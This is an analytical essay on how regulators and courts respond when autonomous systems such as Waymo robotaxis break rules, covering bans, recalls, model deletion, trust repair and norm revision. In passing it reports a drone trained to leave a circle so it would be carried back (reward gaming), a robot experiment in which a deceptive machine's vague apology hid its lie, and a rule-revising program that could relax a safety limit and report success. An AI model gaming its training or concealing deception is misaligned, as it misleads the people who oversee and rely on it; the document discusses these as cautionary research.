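The DMV used its emergency power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

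The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that the incidents the DMV cited went back to May. Waymo may still serve ordinary streets. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

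Waymo pointed out that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That would be a good argument against compensation but a poor one against the order, because a few harmless entries do not show that the next one will be harmless, particularly for workers on foot beside fast-moving cars. A low crash rate across all roads also does not show that Waymo's vehicles are safe in the one type of situation the complaint is about.

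It is less clear whether the order is a sanction. Violations prompted it, and keeping the cars off freeways makes some trips longer and presumably loses the company customers. But its legal basis is danger, and it ends when the danger does. It is best described as a safety restriction with some of the effects of a sanction. It works by incapacitation, since a car that is kept off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, even if its software recognises such zones poorly.

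A financial penalty might have achieved less than the order, because Waymo evidently already wanted to solve the problem and had not managed to. It had voluntarily stopped freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reports that its cars returned in July after a recall. A fine would not have improved the software, though a large enough one might have persuaded Waymo to test the repair for longer before resuming freeway rides.

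The most important change in November was that the DMV, rather than Waymo, now decides when the cars are ready. Waymo judged its own repair in July, but now it must satisfy the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. An outside judge is useful even if everyone at the company is honest, because Waymo loses money every day it waits, while construction workers bear much of the risk if the cars return too soon.

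The ban was still in force in late November, according to the latest reports. By then, Waymo had filed two more recalls and was still working on a way to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There is no sign that the DMV had lifted the restriction by early December.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

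Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives regulators a wider choice of sanctions. An authorised company must answer for how each self-driving vehicle drives, and services without a responsible person in the vehicle need a licensed operator. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human driver did it. The law can therefore record that the vehicle broke a traffic rule without treating the vehicle as an offender.

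The government can then issue three kinds of notice to the company. A compliance notice requires it to correct the problem. A redress notice requires it to put right the loss or inconvenience that the vehicle caused, for example by paying compensation. A monetary penalty is a fine. The Act keeps correction, compensation and punishment separate, but the government can combine them. If a robotaxi blocked a cycle lane and scratched a bicycle, the government could order the company to change the software, compensate the bicycle's owner and pay a fine. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, much as California can with a permit.

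California's notice leads first to a review, and the DMV can apply pressure only by threatening the permit. A British regulator will also be able to impose fines, which are useful when a violation is too serious to ignore but the service is safe enough to continue. The fines will deter only if they are large, and the Act leaves their maximum to regulations. A fixed sum that would deter a start-up could be trivial for a company such as Alphabet.

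The Act is stricter about deception than about driving errors. It makes giving false safety information or withholding safety information a crime, with a heavier penalty if this leads to death or serious injury. Senior managers can be liable as well as the company. The threat of prison is most likely to deter this kind of offence because managers can always choose not to lie to the regulator about how often a car misses a sign, even though they can't promise that it never will.

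Nobody knows yet how well the scheme works. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services starting before then under temporary rules.

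## Correcting the system, restoring trust and revising the rule

A company can pay a fine and compensate the victim, yet keep using the same faulty software. Suppose a delivery robot stops on a narrow pavement because a city bylaw requires robots to stand still when a person is within two metres. A woman in a wheelchair can't get past and has to go round it in the road. The robot has broken another rule, which forbids blocking the pavement. Its developer could reprogram it to look for a wider spot before it meets anyone. The operator owes the woman an explanation and some reason to believe it won't happen again. The city may have to rewrite the bylaw, because any robot that obeys it will sometimes block a pavement.

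When an autonomous system breaks a rule, the system, the relationship with the person wronged and the rule may each need repair, and repairing one does not repair the others. Human rights law addresses the first two. Chatham House explains that a remedy under that law comprises reparation, accountability and measures to prevent a recurrence, but these do not help if the rule itself caused the problem.

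### Orders to stop

According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), the owner of a harmful algorithm can repair it, leave it alone or abandon it, and a court or regulator can force the owner to abandon it. Many owners in that study tried a repair first and abandoned the algorithm later.

The simplest order to write is one to stop using the system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that searched claimants' personal data for likely benefit fraud. Two years earlier, a Finnish tribunal had prohibited a lender from judging applicants by their gender, first language, age and neighbourhood. A stop may also be temporary. In 2020 a British appeal court's ruling halted South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, mainly because that use lacked a proper legal basis and the force had not checked the software for bias. Chatham House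 reports that the police have since brought the technology back for certain uses.

The effect of an order depends on what the system allows its operator to do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages over the following weeks, after training a filter to block the way around its safeguards that had worried the government.

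Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for physical harms and software agents, and mostly legal authority for economic and informational harms. He then examined 40 laws and other governance documents. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. The lack of restart conditions is serious because most operators want to resume and will probably set their own.

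### Orders to behave differently

A judge can tell a person to drive more carefully and expect her to work out how. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out in *Remedies for Robots* that a robot can't obey a court order unless somebody translates it into code, which is often harder than it looks.

Suppose a judge orders a robotaxi company to ensure its cars never pass a stopped school bus. A human driver would know that the order doesn't apply to an empty bus parked outside a garage. An engineer has to decide which signals show that a bus is loading, whether the ban covers the far side of a divided road, and what the car should do if a police officer waves it past. If she programs the order literally, a broken-down bus could trap a car behind it for hours. The car might also stop across a junction and block an ambulance.

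Systems that learn are even harder to correct. Lemley and Casey describe engineers training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and someone carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge, because that had been the quickest way to the centre. A regulator who orders a company to shut down and reset a misbehaving agent could likewise reward the misbehaviour if the agent learns from what follows the reset.

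A court can avoid some of this by ordering a result, such as a maximum rate of violations that an outside tester must confirm, and leaving the engineering to the company. Or it can impose a blunt restriction that anyone can check. For example, a ban on driving during school hours doesn't require a definition of a loading bus, but it also stops thousands of harmless trips.

### Orders to delete a model

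Courts often take away what a defendant gained from a wrong, even if nobody lost the same amount, because it seems unfair to let the defendant keep it. When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, the model is the gain. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore required companies to delete models as well as data.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, after alleging that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.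 In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition, along with a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Deletion prevents the company from profiting and gives others a reason to check where their data comes from. It suits a small model built mainly from unlawful data. It is much harsher if only 10,000 photos out of a billion were unlawful, because the company loses everything it built from the rest. Engineers could instead remove the influence of those photos from the trained model, but they can rarely prove that they have removed all of it. Deleting the original model also takes little away from the company if it has already used that model to train a successor.

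Deletion is also a poor response to a model that misbehaves for an unknown reason. Investigators may need the model to find out why, and a replacement trained the same way could have the same fault. A regulator can instead take the model out of service and order the company to keep a sealed copy.

### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Since Waymo's cars were driving about two million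 miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one cause. Engineers had designed the cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The rules to wait for the bus and not to obstruct it were both sensible, but the software wrongly ranked the second above the first.

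The first event that Waymo attributed to this fault occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating why more cars were passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that prioritizes staying stopped for a loading bus over getting out of the way. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would file a recall for the fix and whether it had stopped driving at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

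The recall publicly stated the defect, its cause and the remedy, which gave NHTSA something definite to check later. It didn't change anything in the cars, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them.

The number of violations depends on who counted them. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) gives the Austin school district's figure for mid-January 2026, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives Atlanta's.

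| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo |
| 19 | Incidents in Austin documented by late November 2025 | Topka |
| 24 | Violations in Austin by mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
| 9 | Violations in Atlanta from May 2025 to January 2026 | Blad |

NHTSA has its own total but keeps it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). None of the events that Waymo linked to the fault involved a collision. The Atlanta count begins in May, months before the August release, so the release probably doesn't explain every violation.

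In November the Austin district complained of five violations after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo was still installing it until the 17th. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are much stronger evidence because every car had the new software by then. They also came after a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park.

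The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. The company could easily have parked its fleet, but nobody in Austin had the authority to make it do so. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in 2026, the company did restrict freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to NHTSA. The district's request would have taken Waymo's cars out of service for more than eight hours each school day. Even so, once violations had continued after the update, restricting driving near bus routes at those times would have been a reasonable precaution.

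The violation of 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose penalties, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the employee answered no. The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

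Changing the order of the car's rules could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and then relied on a wrong answer. Waymo shares responsibility for the violation with the employee, because it decided that a remote answer could override what the car had already detected, and it designed the screen on which the employee saw the bus. A better design might let a remote employee tell a car to keep waiting but require a second person to confirm that it may pass. NHTSA had identified the issue before the incident. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

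Neither investigation has reached a final conclusion. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which would put its findings in early 2027.

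### Evidence that a correction worked

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix was useless. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the update, and 60 in the 50 weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.2. The fix would have reduced violations without ending them.

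The best measure is the number of violations per encounter with a loading bus, because a weekly rate also changes as the fleet grows and schools close. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether 24 violations in Austin is a lot. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is partly unfair, since a single driving system controls the whole fleet and meets far more buses than any person does. But the company can use one car's mistake to correct every car, so a repeat of the same violation by its fleet needs more explanation than a first violation by another human driver.

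A period without violations is evidence too, and its strength can be calculated. If the true rate is p per encounter, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

p = 3/n.

After 30,000 encounters with school buses without a violation, one can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. But this assumes that somebody would have noticed every violation. If only a third of the buses had cameras, the 30,000 encounters would count as 10,000, and the upper limit on the rate would rise to 3 in 10,000. Waymo's eight months without a citation also included the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

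Counting outcomes can't show why they improved. Waymo's cars might now wait for buses correctly, or they might encounter fewer buses because the company changed its routes. Engineers can check by replaying the recorded encounters with both the old and new software. They should also test the cars in situations not used to develop the fix, such as a bus at dusk with one broken light. They also need to look for side effects. For example, a car that never moves again after detecting a flashing red light would pass every school-bus test but could block a fire engine.

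### Trust after an error

People may not believe that a system has been fixed, even when it has. The Austin district heard in early November that the updates were in place, but its cameras then recorded more violations. By January the district was repeating its demand that the cars stay away at school times, while Waymo was saying that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers did. Even if that was true, it didn't explain why the earlier assurance had failed, which parents wanted to know.

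Psychologists and roboticists have tested how people respond to what a machine says after a mistake. In *"I Don't Believe You"* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied it. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied a breach of integrity.

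In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 participants work with a robot that made three errors and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects by the end, and denials were the least effective. That result fits Austin well, since each new violation made the previous assurance look worse.

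The timing of an apology or promise also affects whether it repairs trust. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) simulated an emergency evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology or promise from the robot did little straight after the mistake, but it helped when people were deciding whether to follow the robot again.

The most troubling result comes from *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), which tested 341 people online and another 20 in person. In a simulation, participants had to drive a dying friend to hospital, and a robot assistant falsely warned them that there were police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When participants asked why it had given false information, the robot replied in one of five ways, including a plain "I am sorry", an apology that admitted the deception, and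 one that also explained the reason for it. No reply fully restored trust, but the plain apology did best. It was also the least informative, so people who heard it could go on assuming that the robot had made an honest error.

These experiments lasted minutes, put nobody in real danger, and gave most participants no reason to care about the robot afterwards, so we can't use them to predict how parents will feel about a robotaxi after a year. They also measure how much trust returns, but whether it should return matters more. If a robot is right 70% of the time both before and after its apology, an apology that makes people rely on it more has made them less safe. A developer who chose the wording of an apology by these results alone would choose the reply that concealed the deception.

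A better test is whether people rely on the machine more once it has improved and less if it hasn't. Explanations help with this if they are specific enough to check. For example, a company could tell parents that its cars used to drive on to avoid blocking the bus, and report how many times they have done so each month since. Parents could then judge for themselves, which they can't do if told only that the software has improved, and they would have grounds to complain if the next violation had the same cause. Because one fault can affect thousands of people who never learn of it, Chatham House recommends letting groups complain about a whole system, as well as letting individuals complain about single decisions.

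### Can a machine apologise?

Suppose the delivery robot, after forcing the woman into the road, plays a recording that says, "I'm sorry for the inconvenience." On one view, this repairs nothing, because apologising requires admitting a wrong, accepting responsibility for it and meaning to act differently. On most accounts, current machines can't be responsible for anything, so the robot has nothing to admit. The recording may even make things worse, because the woman gets an apology from a robot that doesn't owe her one, while the company that sent it down a narrow pavement says nothing.

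The other view focuses on what an apology does. It acknowledges that the victim was right to object, puts the facts on record and commits somebody to a change. An official who apologises for a wrong done before she was born does all of this without being to blame. A robot could do the same, and people in the experiments did respond to apologies from machines. The woman might prefer a prompt apology on the pavement to a letter three weeks later.

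The official's apology counts because she speaks for an institution that did the wrong or inherited responsibility for it, and that can keep her promises. A robot's apology can count in the same way if the company has authorised it and stands behind it. The robot could then say, "The company that operates this robot is sorry that it blocked your way. It has recorded the incident and will reply to you by Friday," and this would be a real apology. If nobody at the company reads the record, the message only makes people less likely to complain. Language models increase this risk because a software agent can easily produce a moving apology for any error and promise a change that it has no power to make.

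This view leaves open whether a future machine could apologise on its own behalf. To do so, the machine would have to be an agent that can violate a duty of its own, and its apology would still not replace the company's.

### When the rule is at fault

The company can fix its robot and apologise to the woman, but the next robot to obey the bylaw will block a pavement too, so the violation is evidence against the rule. It is hard to tell such cases from those where only the agent is at fault.

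The number of violations is a poor guide to whether a rule should be revised. Austin's school district issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, but hardly anyone concludes that drivers should be free to pass them, because the rule protects children. A rule is suspect if obeying it defeats its purpose or makes another duty impossible to fulfil. It is also suspect if well-designed systems from different developers break it in the same circumstances, since they are unlikely to share a fault. If only one company's cars break the rule, the company should check its software first.

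The response should also depend on why the rule was broken. Slavkovik and colleagues see an open protest as a signal for reform, and an unintentional violation as usually needing only a clearer sign or a machine-readable map.

### Revising a norm while the system runs

Engineers have considered letting a program revise the norms of a system of agents as it runs. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* writes a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. Its main example is a road 10 km long with a limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000:

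(on the road; F(faster than 15 km/h); no deadline; €10,000).

The designer also has a goal, that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on the road. The revision then proceeds in steps.

1. A monitor records whether each car obeyed the limit, in what circumstances, and how long it took.
2. The program compares obedience with the goal. A car that drives at the limit needs 10/15 of an hour, or 40 minutes, so every car that obeys misses the goal.
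3. It chooses a direction. If obeying a norm prevents the goal, the norm is too strict and needs relaxing. If breaking it prevents the goal and agents often break it, the norm may need strengthening.
4. It replaces the norm and goes on monitoring.

If Viol(N) is the set of possible courses of events that violate the norms N, then N′ relaxes N when Viol(N′) is a proper subset of Viol(N), so that N′ allows everything N allowed and more. N′ strengthens N when Viol(N) is a proper subset of Viol(N′). Any other replacement is an alteration, such as giving priority on a narrow road to cars from the left instead of the right. The effects of an alteration are harder to predict, because it forbids some things that were allowed before and allows some that were forbidden.

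The limit can be relaxed by changing its condition, its content or its deadline. The results follow from simple arithmetic.

| Revised limit | Time at the limit | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h, only in heavy traffic | 40 minutes in heavy traffic | Only when traffic is light |
| 20 km/h on the whole road | 30 minutes | Yes |
| 15 km/h on the first half only | 20 minutes for the first half | Yes, if the car averages at least 20 km/h on the second |

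*Reasoning about Norms Revision* also mentions the option of keeping the limit and cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5. More cars would then break the limit and arrive in time. This is a bad way to achieve the goal, because cars that obey the law would still be late and their developers would learn that the city doesn't expect cars to keep to its posted limits. If the city wants cars to drive at 20, it should change the limit to allow it.

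The proposal is preliminary. It assumes perfect monitors and includes no experiments. It also assumes that somebody has told the program what each norm is for, which is where a real system would be most likely to go wrong. Cities usually set a 15 km/h limit because children play in the street, not to regulate journey times. A program whose only goal is a 35-minute journey time will relax the limit and report success, even if this puts the children at risk.

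Even a program with the right goal may lack the evidence to evaluate a rule that prevents rare disasters. Suppose that one illegal pass of a school bus in 100,000 kills a child. There is then about a 93% chance that 7,000 such passes cause no deaths. A program that learned from those 7,000 cases would probably relax the rule, because passing a bus would appear to save time and do no harm. People have to judge rules like this by what they know about children and moving cars, and can't wait for violations to show whether the rule is needed.

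Automatic revision also suits digital platforms better than streets, because software agents on a trading platform can read a new rule in milliseconds, while pedestrians who rely on a speed limit can't keep up with one that changes while the system runs. In both settings, the monitor should assess conduct against the norm in force at the time, so that relaxing a norm later doesn't erase earlier violations.

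That also removes one incentive to break a rule in the hope of changing it, an incentive that is strongest for large operators. Suppose a city's program relaxes a parking rule whenever more than 30% of trips violate it, on the assumption that a widely ignored rule is unsuitable. A company with 40% of the trips could get the rule relaxed on its own by instructing its cars to ignore it. Smaller companies that obeyed the rule would lose business in the meantime, and cyclists, whose trips the program doesn't count, would have no influence.

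Excluding trolls from reform, as Slavkovik and colleagues propose, wouldn't stop this company, because its lawyers can describe its illegal parking as a principled protest. A city could make the tactic less rewarding by counting operators instead of trips, continuing to fine violations while it reviews the rule, and consulting the people the rule protects before changing anything.

It could also give more weight to evidence from operators that comply. On the 10 km road, one car that obeys the limit and records a time of 40 minutes shows that the rule conflicts with the goal, without anyone having to break the rule. The delivery robot's operator could similarly send the city a map of every pavement too narrow for its robots to obey the bylaw without blocking someone's way.
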